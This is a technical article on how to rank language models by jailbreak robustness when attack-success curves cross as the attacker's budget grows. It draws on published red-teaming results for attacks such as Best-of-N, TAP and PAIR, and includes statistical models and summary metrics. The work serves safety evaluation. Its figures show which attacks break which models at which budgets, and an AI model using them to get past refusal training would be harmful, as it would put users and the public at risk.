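# Ranking model robustness when attack-effort curves cross

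## Attack-effort curves and what a crossing is

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and testers attack the models to check how well that training holds. An attack here is any procedure for getting a model to give the harmful answer. A judge, often another language model, decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Testers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which the attack works. That share depends on how long the attacker keeps trying, so two models can swap places in a robustness ranking as the number of tries grows.

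Suppose a tester runs one attack on two invented models, A and B, using the same 100 harmful requests for both and giving up on a request after 100 attempts. The share of requests broken so far looks like this:

| Attempts allowed | 1 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 50 to 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 45% | 60% |
| Model B | 10% | 25% | 30% | 35% |

(The steps are artificial. Every first success falls on attempt 1, 10, 50 or 100, so that a reader can check the sums by hand.)

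On the first attempt, the attack succeeds five times as often against B as against A, but after a hundred attempts it has broken 60 requests on A and only 35 on B. A is more robust against someone who tries once and gives up, while B is probably more robust against someone who leaves a script running overnight. Ranking the two models overall requires an assumption about the attacker, or about how much an early failure matters compared with a late one.

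### Budget, effort and the curve

The *attacker budget*, written b, is the most an attacker can spend on one harmful request. Testers measure it in attempts, queries, computation, hours or money. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target model. Every attacker without inside access has to make these calls, and anyone can count them, whereas outsiders can only estimate the computation inside a closed commercial model.

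*Effort to first success*, T, is what the attack has spent on a request when it first succeeds. T is a random variable, partly because requests differ in difficulty and partly because chance enters into both the attack and the model's answers, so that a second run on the same request may succeed sooner or later than the first. The *attack-effort curve* is the cumulative distribution of T:

F(b) = P(T ≤ b)

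In a test, F(b) is the fraction of requests broken within budget b. Its complement, 1 − F(b) = P(T > b), is the *survival curve*, the fraction still unbroken at b. The name and many of the methods come from medical statistics. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies those methods to AI agents that attackers lead through a harmful task over several turns of conversation. It calls F the discovery function and treats a steep one as a sign of a fragile agent.

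When the budget is a number of attempts, F(N) has a more familiar name, *ASR@N*, the attack success rate within N attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a formal definition. Let s(i, j) be 1 if the j-th attempt on request i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let there be K requests. Then

ASR@N = E[ (1/K) · Σᵢ max( s(i,1), …, s(i,N) ) ]

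where the maximum becomes 1 as soon as any attempt on that request has worked. A bare "ASR" usually means ASR@1.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports three points on a measured curve. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt independently had the same chance of success, the rate after N attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^N, or about 38% at ten and over 99% at a hundred. The measured curve flattened long before that, so its first point alone could not have predicted its shape.

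F never falls as the attempt budget grows, because an attack that succeeds within 10 attempts has also succeeded within 100. This is guaranteed only when the tester runs a single attack once and reads the results at several budgets. If the tester starts a new run for each budget, F can dip by chance. It can also dip if the attack plans around its budget, because the attack is then in effect a different one at 10 attempts than at 100.

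F also does not have to reach 100%. Some of the attacks that He and colleagues tested use a short, fixed list of prepared templates, each tried once, so their curves are flat after the last template.

More often the tester stops first. Model A in the table has 40 requests that no attempt broke, and model B has 65. For these the tester knows only that T is greater than 100. Attempt 101 might have worked, or no attempt ever would. Statisticians call such observations *right-censored*, or just *censored*, and use the same term for a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. Talokar and colleagues tried up to ten attack strategies on each of 176 prompts. They treated every prompt that survived all ten as censored at ten and estimated F with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts a censored case as a survivor until observation stops and leaves it out of the calculation after that.

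Dropping the censored requests is a serious mistake because it leaves out the cases in which a model did best. Among the requests that the attack broke, the average effort is about 49 attempts for model A and 26 for model B. These averages make B look much easier to break, although it withstood the attack on nearly two thirds of the requests.

A *crossing* occurs between two budgets when one model has the lower success rate at the smaller budget and the other has the lower rate at the larger. Models A and B cross between attempts 49 and 50. A tester who had looked only at 1, 10 and 100 attempts would know only that there was a crossing somewhere between 10 and 100. The *tested range* runs from the smallest budget tried to the largest. Two curves that don't cross within this range may still cross outside it.

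### Two models under one attack, or two attacks on one model

An attack-effort curve belongs to a combination of model, attack, set of requests and judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, points out that a budget curve describes the attack generator and the judge as well as the model, and is "not a model-only property".

Results from He and colleagues support this. They ran eleven attacks on five models, using 200 harmful requests and up to 100 calls per request. OpenAI's GPT-4o was much safer than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B against an attack called Best-of-N, which broke GPT-4o on 54.5% of the requests and Llama on 96.0%. But GPT-4o was less safe against another attack, CipherChat, which broke it on 96.0% of the requests and Llama on 84.5%.

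To compare two models, a tester has to hold the attack, the requests and the judge fixed and change only the model. Much of the published evidence on crossing curves instead comes from fixing the model and changing the attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found that the attack TAP succeeded more often than Best-of-N at five calls (60.5% to 43.5%) but less often at a hundred (91.5% to 96.0%). Feng and colleagues saw a similar swap on GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack with the lower ASR@1 was ahead by the fifteenth attempt.

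*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) contains a larger reversal, on the open model Vicuna. One attack's score rose from 32% under the original test protocols to 66% under revised ones, while another's fell from 64% to 16%. This is weaker evidence of a crossing, because the revision changed how many starting points the second attack had as well as how many answers it could collect, so the scores do not cleanly compare two curves at two budgets.

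Results of this kind show which attack works best at a given budget, but they don't show which of two models is safer. TAP could work better at small budgets and Best-of-N at large ones against both models, even if one model were safer than the other at every budget.

Some comparisons of several models under the same attack show no crossing. Talokar and colleagues tested five models and found the same ranking at every number of strategies from one to ten. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, so the newer model was more robust at both budgets.

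But crossings between models do occur, and the results of He and colleagues imply one. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N broke the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on 93.0% of requests and the 8-billion-parameter version on 96.0%. Yet it used fewer calls on average against the larger model (23.0 against 27.4, counting an unbroken request as 100). Both results can hold only if the curves cross, though the gap of six requests in 200 may be due to chance.

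### Where the curve comes from

The idea of plotting robustness against the attacker's means is older than the chatbots. Image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, make mistakes when somebody alters a picture in ways too slight for a person to notice. Researchers used to fix a maximum size of alteration, ε, and report the share of pictures that some alteration within that limit could spoil. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, objected that the choice of ε was somewhat arbitrary and proposed to treat robustness as a function of it. For a classifier f and a picture x whose correct label is y, their robustness curve is

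r(ε) = P( there is an x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y )

where ‖x − x′‖ measures the size of the change. At ε = 0 the curve gives the ordinary error rate on unaltered pictures. The budget here is the size of the alteration, and the curve can only rise, for the same reason as before.

The proposal responded to a common practice of reporting robustness at a single ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, reviewed 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one ε. They also proved that, for any two finite sets of thresholds with no member in common, there exist a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every threshold in the first set and the other is more robust at every threshold in the second. Curves can therefore cross any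 number of times, and testing at a few thresholds cannot rule out crossings elsewhere.

For language models there is no agreed distance between a harmful request and its disguises, so testers measure the attacker's effort instead, in attempts, calls or computation. An image has a shortest distance to a misclassified neighbour whether or not anyone finds it, and a real attack gives a lower bound on the true curve. Effort to first success, however, is defined only for a particular attack, so the attack has to stay fixed when the models change.

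The same kind of curve appeared earlier in computer science, in the study of Las Vegas algorithms. These are randomised procedures whose answers are always correct but whose running time varies from run to run. In *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, which dates from 1998, Hoos and Stützle (2013) argued for comparing such algorithms by their run-time distribution, P(RT ≤ t), the probability of a solution within time t. If the solution is a successful attack, this distribution is F, although the algorithm's designer wants the curve high and the model's developer wants it low.

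They also plotted the curves of two algorithms on one problem, and the curves cross at about 120 steps. One algorithm was quick at first but levelled off near a 9% chance of success, while the other started slowly and kept climbing. They noted that which algorithm wins depends on the cutoff time the experimenter chose.

On their account, what a user needs to know about running time depends on the user's situation. With unlimited time, the average may be enough. With a deadline, only the probability of finishing in time matters. If a solution loses value over time, the user needs the whole distribution of running times. They also warned that a curve averaged over many unlike problems mixes the algorithm's randomness with differences between the problems, and its shape may not match the curve for any single problem. This warning applies directly to an attack-effort curve over 100 assorted requests,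 which is an average of this kind.

### Total and partial orders

A *total order* ranks every pair of models, placing one above the other or both level. Any leaderboard is a total order. A *partial order* may leave some pairs unranked, but if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X must rank above Z.

Risse and colleagues measured the error rates of classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Three of their classifiers, which differ in how their developers trained them, make a compact example:

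| Largest change to any colour value | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robust-loss training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% |

Under one rule, a model ranks above another only if its error rate is no higher at any tested budget and lower at one or more. The classifier with standard training ranks below the other two under this rule, which requires no assumptions about attackers. The curves of the other two cross between 1/255 and 4/255, so the rule ranks neither above the other and the two are *incomparable*.

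The two classifiers are incomparable, not tied. If they were tied, any improvement to one would put it ahead. But if the adversarially trained classifier's error rate were one percentage point lower in every row, it would still lose to its rival at 4/255 and 8/255 and still win at 1/255, so the pair would remain incomparable. A leaderboard would be wrong to list them as tied or to rank either first without naming a budget.

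Models A and B are in the same position, and an analyst can compare them in four ways. The first is to reduce each curve to a single number, such as ASR@100 or an average effort. This always produces a total order, but the choice of number depends on an unstated assumption about attackers. The second, more cautious option is to rank a pair only when one curve dominates the other and leave the rest unranked. The third, near-dominance, relaxes that rule by ignoring a violation that is small relative to the whole gap between the curves. The fourth is to state how the expected attackers are spread over budgets, weight the curves accordingly, and accept that the ranking will change if the forecast does.

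## Why the curves of two models cross, and where it has been seen

In the simplest attack on a language model, the attacker sends a harmful request repeatedly, with small random changes, until the model gives a harmful answer. Under this attack, two models' curves can cross when one model complies almost immediately with a few requests and hardly ever with many others, while the other model is moderately weak on nearly all of them. The first model looks worse after one attempt but better after a hundred, because its easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are very hard to get through.

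### Every request has its own chance of breaking

Let θ be the probability that a single attempt on a given request succeeds. Suppose that attempts are independent and that θ stays the same from one attempt to the next. The request then survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N, and averaging over all requests gives

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^N]

At N = 1 the right-hand side is E[θ], so the average chance sets the start of the curve. At large N, only requests with θ near zero still add anything to the average. A request with θ = 0.05 has a 0.6% chance of surviving a hundred attempts, while one with θ = 0.001 has a 90% chance. The tail of the curve therefore depends on how many requests have a θ close to zero.

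Two models can have the same ASR at the first attempt and very different ASRs after many. If all 100 requests have θ = 0.05 on one model, while on another 5 requests always break and 95 never do, ASR@1 is 5% for both, but ASR@100 is 99.4% for the first and 5% for the second. More generally, (1 − θ)^N is a convex function of θ, so for any N above 1, more spread in θ around the same average lowers ASR@N. This would explain why the measured curve for Claude Opus 4.5 flattened so much earlier than it would if every request had the same θ.

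*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the same idea to resolve an apparent contradiction. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Yet researchers who averaged over many problems or harmful requests found that the negative logarithm of the success rate falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. (When the success rate is near 100%, that quantity is almost equal to the unbroken share.) These results can both be true if the distribution of θ has a heavy tail of very small values, because harder and harder requests dominate the average as the easier ones are broken.

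### The Beta model

Feng and colleagues turn this into a usable formula by assuming that θ follows a Beta distribution. This is a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with a density proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1) and an average of α/(α + β). Both parameters are positive, and a small α piles requests up near θ = 0. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives

ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

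where B, the Beta function, is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. For large N, the unbroken share is roughly

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The exponent α thus sets the speed of the decline. With α = 1, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share to about a tenth of what it was, whereas with α = 0.1 they cut it only to about 79%. (Feng and colleagues remark in one passage that a small α makes the risk grow quickly, but their own theorem implies the reverse.)

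Feng and colleagues fitted the model to twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. Nine of the twelve fits passed statistical tests, one was marginal and two failed. For those three, they point to borderline test results or too many requests with θ near 0 or 1. The formula implies that every request breaks eventually. For cases where some never do, they add a fraction π of requests with θ = 0, and the curve levels off at 1 − π. Fitting the formula to data is safer than extrapolating from it to budgets nobody has tried.

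From here on, the worked example uses two new invented models, also named A and B, with Beta-distributed chances. The earlier pair had step-shaped curves, which made the sums easy, but independent attempts with a fixed θ cannot produce such curves because each further attempt adds less to the curve than the one before.

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (α = 1, β = 19) | 5.0% | 20.8% | 24.0% | 34.5% | 84.0% |
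| Model B (α = 0.1, β = 0.9) | 10.0% | 21.0% | 22.3% | 26.0% | 41.0% |

For model A, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is 19/(19 + N). The average chance that a single attempt succeeds is twice as high for model B, but it varies sharply between requests. On about 8% of requests, a single attempt against B is more likely than not to succeed, and on about 49% it has less than one chance in a thousand. For model A, almost no requests are that easy and only about 2% are that hard. An attacker with one attempt is therefore more likely to succeed against B, but an attacker with a hundred attempts is twice as likely to succeed against A as against B.

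### Two Beta curves cross at most once

Whether two such curves cross depends on only two comparisons. Write S(N) for the unbroken share after N attempts. From the formula above,

S(N + 1) / S(N) = (β + N) / (α + β + N)

This is the probability that a request which has survived N attempts also survives the next one. Now let R(N) = S_A(N) / S_B(N), the unbroken share of model A divided by that of model B. Before any attempt R is 1, and A has the lower success rate whenever R is above 1. Dividing the survival factor of A by that of B and multiplying out shows that R rises at the next attempt exactly when

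(α_B − α_A) · N + (α_B · β_A − α_A · β_B) > 0

The left-hand side is linear in N, so its sign changes at most once. R therefore changes direction at most once. Since R starts at 1, it can pass back through 1 at most once, so the two curves can cross at most once.

At N = 0 the line is positive exactly when B has the higher ASR@1. For large N its sign is that of α_B − α_A. If the order of the models by ASR@1 agrees with their order by α, R moves in one direction throughout and the curves never cross. If the two orders disagree, R turns round. It then behaves like a constant times N^(α_B − α_A), so it ends up on the other side of 1 however large the early lead was. Two Beta curves cross, then, exactly when the model with the higher ASR@1 has the lower α. (A tie in either comparison means no crossing.)

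For the worked example, the line is 1 − 0.9N, which is positive at N = 0 and N = 1 and negative from N = 2 onwards. The first attempt breaks 5% of requests on A and 10% on B. The second breaks 4.8% of the survivors on A and 5.0% on B. By the third attempt the figures are 4.5% and 3.3%, and by the hundredth they are 0.8% and 0.1%. A is therefore weaker than B on each attempt from the third on. But because the first two attempts succeed more often on B, A's cumulative success rate stays below B's through the fifth attempt and overtakes it at the sixth.

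### When the Beta model does not hold

Other distributions of θ allow more crossings. Here are two more invented models, C and D, with 100 requests each and only four levels of difficulty:

| Chance of success per attempt | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests on model C | 5 | 45 | 20 | 30 |
| Requests on model D | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
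|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 9.7% | 36.2% | 62.7% | 70.0% |
| Model D | 12.5% | 27.8% | 61.7% | 80.0% |

Model C is safer at one attempt because D has more requests that break at once. D is safer at ten and at a hundred because C has more requests that break within a few dozen attempts. C is safer again at a thousand because D has fewer requests that never break. A tester who fitted Beta curves to the first hundred attempts would have ruled out this second crossing by assumption.

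The behaviour at very large budgets does not depend on the Beta assumption. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, need only an assumption about the safest requests. Let θ₀ be the lowest chance that requests approach, and let ν measure how rare the requests near that minimum are. Then for large N the unbroken share behaves like

constant · (1 − θ₀)^N · N^(−ν)

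If some requests are almost perfectly safe, θ₀ is zero and the unbroken share declines as a power of N, as in the Beta model, where ν equals α. If even the safest request has some real chance of breaking, θ₀ is above zero and the exponential factor makes the unbroken share fall much faster. A model with θ₀ above zero will therefore eventually have a higher attack success rate than one with θ₀ equal to zero, whatever their rates on the first attempt.

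Halder and colleagues report that when they added adversarial text to the requests, the curve for GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law, while the failure probability for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell faster than any power law. A strong attack can thus change the shape of a model's curve as well as its height, so two models' curves that cross under one attack may not cross under another.

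*Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that attack success follows no fixed power law in tests of about 10,000 attempts per prompt on open-weight models of intermediate size. If so, an α fitted at small budgets describes a model only at those budgets, and two models' curves could cross even when their fitted parameters imply no crossing.

The assumption of independent attempts fails for attacks that learn from the model's answers. With independent attempts and a fixed θ, ASR@5 can be at most five times ASR@1. In tests by He and colleagues on JailbreakBench, another standard set of requests, the attack PAIR succeeded on 0.8% of requests at one call and 29.8% at five, averaged over five models, or 37 times as many. PAIR uses the previous answer to write each new prompt, so its later attempts are better than its first. Against such an attack, curves may also cross because the attacker learns more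 from one model's refusals than from the other's.

### Crossings measured between models

The oldest clear measurements come from image classifiers, where a picture's distance to the nearest misclassified neighbour plays the part that θ plays for a request. The three classifiers from Risse and colleagues in the previous section belong to a set of five. Ranked from most to least robust, the order of all five changes as follows:

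| Largest change to any colour value | Order, with error rates |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | adversarial (38%), margin + adversarial (42%), robust-loss (43%), universal margin (54%), standard (60%) |
| 4/255 | robust-loss (57%), margin + adversarial (63%), adversarial (68%), universal margin (74%), standard (99%) |
| 8/255 | robust-loss (73%), margin + adversarial (84%), universal margin (91%), adversarial (92%), standard (100%) |

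"Margin" training pushes the boundary between categories away from the training pictures, and the "universal" version does so for several measures of distance at once. Across the three thresholds, adversarial training drops from first place to third and then to fourth. All three lie within the range that researchers commonly used for these photographs, so a developer could have reported a favourable one in good faith.

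Their proof that curves can cross any number of times uses data points on a line, which each classifier cuts at one place. Points of one category lie just beyond the first cut and points of the other category just beyond the second. As the permitted change grows, the two classifiers lose points alternately, one at a time. The first point lost counts half as much as each later one, so whichever classifier has just lost a point is always behind. Curves for repeated independent attempts have to keep flattening, so no such construction works for them, but models C and D show that they can also cross more than once.

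The fits by Feng and colleagues allow a direct test of the single-crossing rule on language models. They attacked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B with the same three attacks and drew 10,000 attempts per request to measure success rates up to ASR@1000. The two judges were GPT-4.1-mini itself and a classifier supplied with HarmBench. In the table, ASR@1 is α/(α + β) from the fitted parameters, ASR@1000 is measured, and each cell lists GPT-4.1-mini first.

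| Attack and judge | ASR@1 | α | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, HarmBench judge | 26.7% / 68.2% | 0.16 / 1.44 | 75.2% / 100.0% |
| ADV-LLM, GPT judge | 23.1% / 56.7% | 0.15 / 1.01 | 72.2% / 99.3% |
| Text augmentation, HarmBench judge | 14.7% / 5.4% | 0.37 / 0.81 | 92.6% / 97.6% |
| Text augmentation, GPT judge | 12.9% / 3.2% | 0.31 / 0.54 | 88.6% / 88.0% |
| Jailbreak-R1, HarmBench judge | 20.1% / 10.3% | 0.99 / 0.64 | 100.0% / 98.7% |
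| Jailbreak-R1, GPT judge | 15.1% / 6.2% | 0.72 / 0.51 | 98.4% / 92.7% |

Under ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1, the order by ASR@1 agrees with the order by α, and the models rank the same way at one attempt and at a thousand. Under text augmentation the two orders disagree, so the rule predicts a crossing, and the curves do cross with the HarmBench judge. The attack's success rate on Llama starts at about a third of its rate on GPT-4.1-mini and ends higher. The fitted curves meet at around 50 attempts, when the attack has succeeded on about 70% of requests for either model.

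With the GPT judge, the fitted curves also cross, at a few hundred attempts, but in the measured data Llama is still slightly safer at a thousand. The gap is 0.6 percentage points, or about one request in 159, so the two models are practically level and their curves may cross a little later. Changing the judge moved the crossing from about 50 attempts to beyond the end of the test, if the curves cross at all.

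The other crossing between models is the one already noted between the two sizes of Llama-3.1 in the results of He and colleagues, and a short calculation shows why it follows from their figures. An attack makes call number b + 1 on a request only if the first b calls have failed, so

average calls = 100 − (ASR@1 + ASR@2 + … + ASR@99)

with the rates written as fractions. Under Best-of-N, which is essentially the text augmentation attack from the table above, the averages of 27.4 and 23.0 calls mean that the 99 success rates add up to 72.6 for the smaller model and 77.0 for the larger one, or 73% and 78% per budget on average. The larger model must have had the higher success rate at some budget below 100. Yet at 100 it had the lower one, so the curves cross in between.

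The other results He and colleagues report for this attack show the same pattern. On JailbreakBench, the smaller model had an ASR@100 of 95.0% and averaged 32.8 calls, while the larger had 88.0% and 29.6 calls. In a second set of HarmBench figures, the smaller model had 95.5% and 27.8 calls, and the larger had 92.5% and 23.4. Chance is a less likely explanation when all three results go in the same direction, but the two HarmBench sets use the same requests, so they are not independent evidence.

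Another attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, gives weaker evidence of a crossing. On HarmBench it broke the smaller Llama on more requests than the larger one (92.0% against 89.5%) but used slightly more calls on it (22.7 against 21.6), which again implies a crossing. But on JailbreakBench the larger model did worse on both measures. Even when ASR@100 and average calls favour the same model, the curves may still have crossed, perhaps twice.

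### Attacks that change places

The curves of two attacks on a single model can cross for the same reason, since θ depends on the attack as well as the model. On GPT-4.1-mini with the HarmBench judge, ADV-LLM has a higher ASR@1 than text augmentation (26.7% against 14.7%) but a lower α (0.16 against 0.37). The fitted curves cross at about the ninth attempt, which is consistent with the swap that Feng and colleagues measured by the fifteenth. By a thousand attempts, text augmentation's lead had grown, with a success rate of 92.6% against 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

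On JailbreakBench, He and colleagues ranked eight attacks at six budgets by their average success rate over five models. TAP leads Best-of-N at the smaller budgets, as it did for one model on HarmBench, until the two tie at 59.6% at 30 calls. Best-of-N is ahead at 50 and 100 calls. PAIR rises from eighth place at one call to third at five, then falls to sixth at 100. Only first place never changes. ReNeLLM holds it at every budget, with a success rate of 40.4% at one call and 99.4% at 100.

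In a separate test on three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6), ReNeLLM was ahead of TAP at 10 calls, behind at 15 and ahead again at 20, each time by a percentage point or less. This double crossing could be real, since neither attack makes independent attempts, but each gap is at most about three requests in 300.

### Where the order held

Crossings are not the rule. In the stable ranking that Talokar and colleagues found, Qwen3-Next was the easiest agent to lead through a harmful task, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A second measure, which gives partial credit for the harmful steps an agent completes, produced the same order:

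| Agent | Score after 5 strategies | Score after 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

Most of the gaps between models are wide, and the scores rise by similar amounts, so the order had little room to change. The exception is the last pair, whose scores differ by less than two points, with margins of error of more than five. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, 45.9 against 35.1 for Qwen3-Next, when the attack was a single direct prompt instead of a multi-turn strategy. This does not count as a crossing because it comes from a different attack, not a smaller budget for the same one.

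Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, offer a second case, with four open models, 50 requests and up to 100 attempts on each. They grade answers for harm from 0 to 5. The table gives the share of requests on which an attack reached at least 4, and after the stroke the share on which it reached 5:

| Attempts allowed | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% / 28% | 74% / 46% | 90% / 72% |
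| gpt-oss-20b | 76% / 48% | 96% / 78% | 100% / 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% / 36% | 100% / 68% | 100% / 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 62% | 100% / 88% | 100% / 94% |

At either threshold, no model overtakes another as the budget grows, though several end up tied because the attack has succeeded on every request. But changing the threshold while keeping the budget at ten attempts reverses the ranking of gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-70B. Within that budget, the attack got a seriously harmful answer from Llama more often than from gpt-oss-20b (96% versus 76%), but an answer of the worst grade less often (36% versus 48%).

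## Ranking by a single summary number

A buyer choosing between models A and B must pick one, a regulator with a minimum standard must pass or fail each, and a developer with two candidate versions usually releases only one. All three must decide even when the curves cross. If the analyst does not rank the models, these people will do it themselves, perhaps by price or by whichever robustness figure they saw first. Reducing each curve to one number by a published rule at least lets others see how the models were ranked.

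In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plotted attack success against computation for 56 combinations of model, attack and request set. They propose a summary number because they consider these curves rich in detail but difficult to compare systematically. They also point to classical security, where engineers rate a system by its work factor, the computation needed to break it. Talokar and colleagues argue that evaluating agents at several arbitrary budgets makes them harder to compare directly, and that a number that accounts for cost can separate agents with similar final success rates.

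Choosing the summary number before the test also stops a developer from picking a flattering size of alteration afterwards. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs at a range of permitted alteration sizes, measured by straight-line distance, and 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places as the size changed. The summary number may still suit one kind of model better than another.

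### What each number keeps and discards

The *final ASR* is the success rate at the largest budget tried, such as ASR@100. It ignores success rates at smaller budgets. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models, one of which writes a defamatory article at the first request while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Both have a final ASR of 100%. In measurements by He and colleagues, the attack AutoDAN had the same final ASR, 29.5% after 100 calls, on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o. Their averages imply that successful requests took about 24 calls on Llama and 41 on GPT-4o.

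The *budget to a threshold*, or Budget@τ, is the smallest budget at which the success rate reaches a chosen share τ. With τ at 50% it is the median effort. For models A and B, counted in attempts, it comes to:

| Share of requests broken | 10% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 19 | 171 |
| Model B | 1 | 5 | 9 | 527 | about 5 billion |

A is safer at a threshold of 10%, the two tie at 20%, and B is safer from 25% upwards. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of τ, just as it depends on the choice of budget for ASR@N. This metric also doesn't distinguish between models that never reach the threshold. Ehghaghi and colleagues set their version, C@τ, to infinity for all of them. For Tulu3-SFT, an open model at an early stage of its safety training, C@0.5 is infinite under two attacks that ended at 31% and 42%. A third attack ended at 50% on average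 and gave a C@0.5 of 52.4 trillion operations, but this figure would also have been infinite if the attack had ended slightly lower.

C@τ also differs from the median because it is the average computation spent per request by the time a share τ has broken, and requests that break early use no further computation. Counted in attempts instead of computation, C@0.5 is 13.4 for model A and 293 for model B, well below the medians of 19 and 527. An attacker who made at most 13 attempts per request against A would break about 41% of requests rather than half.

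The average calls that He and colleagues report are a case of *restricted mean effort*, in which an unbroken request counts as stopping at a chosen *horizon*, H. With S(N) again the unbroken share after N attempts, the earlier formula becomes

restricted mean effort = 1 + S(1) + … + S(H − 1) = H − [F(1) + … + F(H − 1)]

A higher value means a safer model. *Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery*, which Talokar and colleagues introduced, adds up the success rates directly:

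RMJD(H) = F(1) + F(2) + … + F(H)

A lower RMJD means a safer model. RMJD carries almost the same information as restricted mean effort, since RMJD(H) equals H + F(H) minus the restricted mean effort. In the worked example, model A is safer by RMJD for horizons up to 8, and B is safer from 9 onwards. The ranking by restricted mean effort changes one attempt later, between 9 and 10, because the effort at horizon H depends only on the first H − 1 success rates.

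Both averages use the whole curve up to the horizon and give every budget in it equal weight, but curves with very different shapes can have the same average. Suppose half the requests on model A break at the first call and the rest never do, while on model B half break at call 50 and half at call 51. With a horizon of 100, both models average 50.5 calls, although the attack breaks only half the requests on model A and all of them on model B. The average also requires an attack that makes repeated attempts, so He and colleagues omit it for their fixed-template attacks.

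The *area under the risk-compute curve* is similar, but its horizontal axis is the average computation already spent per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues divide this area by the largest value on that axis and call the result *average efficiency*. Lower values mean a safer model. Their formula gives the average height of the curve, a number between 0 and 1, but their tables list average efficiency in risk per trillion operations, which would require dividing by computation a second time.

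The printed formula for average efficiency can rank the wrong model first even when the curves do not cross. Suppose 50 of 100 requests on one model break at attempt 1 and the other 50 at attempt 10. A second model is identical, except that 10 of the later 50 requests do not break within 100 attempts. The second model is clearly safer, but its average efficiency is 0.74, compared with 0.48 for the first, so the formula ranks it as less safe. Its score is higher because the attacker keeps using computation on the ten unbroken requests after the success rate has reached 90%. Dividing by computation again gives the right order in this example, but not always.

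The *fitted exponent* α describes only how fast the unbroken share shrinks at large budgets, and a lower value is safer. It leaves out the constant Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), which sets the starting level of that decline. A Beta model with α = 1 and β = 1 has the same exponent as model A, but an ASR@1 of 50% instead of 5%. The exponent can also rank two models wrongly throughout the range of budgets that matters to a tester. In Feng and colleagues' text augmentation results with the GPT judge, GPT-4.1-mini has the lower exponent, but Llama-3.1-8B was still slightly safer when the test ended.

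Feng and colleagues also use the exponent to estimate budgets beyond those tested. From the success rate after n attempts, the budget needed to reach a share τ is roughly

n · [ (1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ) ]^(1/α)

Extrapolating from 200 attempts per request gave predictions of 466, 382 and 197 attempts to reach 95% in three cases where the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. α was between 0.64 and 0.81 in those cases. When α is small, the exponent 1/α is large and magnifies every error. For model B, with the estimate anchored at 100 attempts, raising α from 0.10 to 0.11 cuts the estimated number of attempts needed to reach 90% from about five billion to about one billion.

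For image classifiers, Scionis and colleagues propose the *Defense Optimality Index*. They record the size of the smallest alteration that a set of attacks needed to fool a classifier on each picture, and plot the share of pictures still correctly classified as the permitted alteration grows. The index divides the area under this curve by the area under the curve of an imaginary best defence, which is given, for each picture, the largest size recorded for any classifier in the pool. Each area equals the average of the recorded sizes, so the index ranks classifiers by how far, on average, an attacker has to alter a picture. Adding a strong classifier to the pool lowers the other classifiers' scores but cannot change their order.

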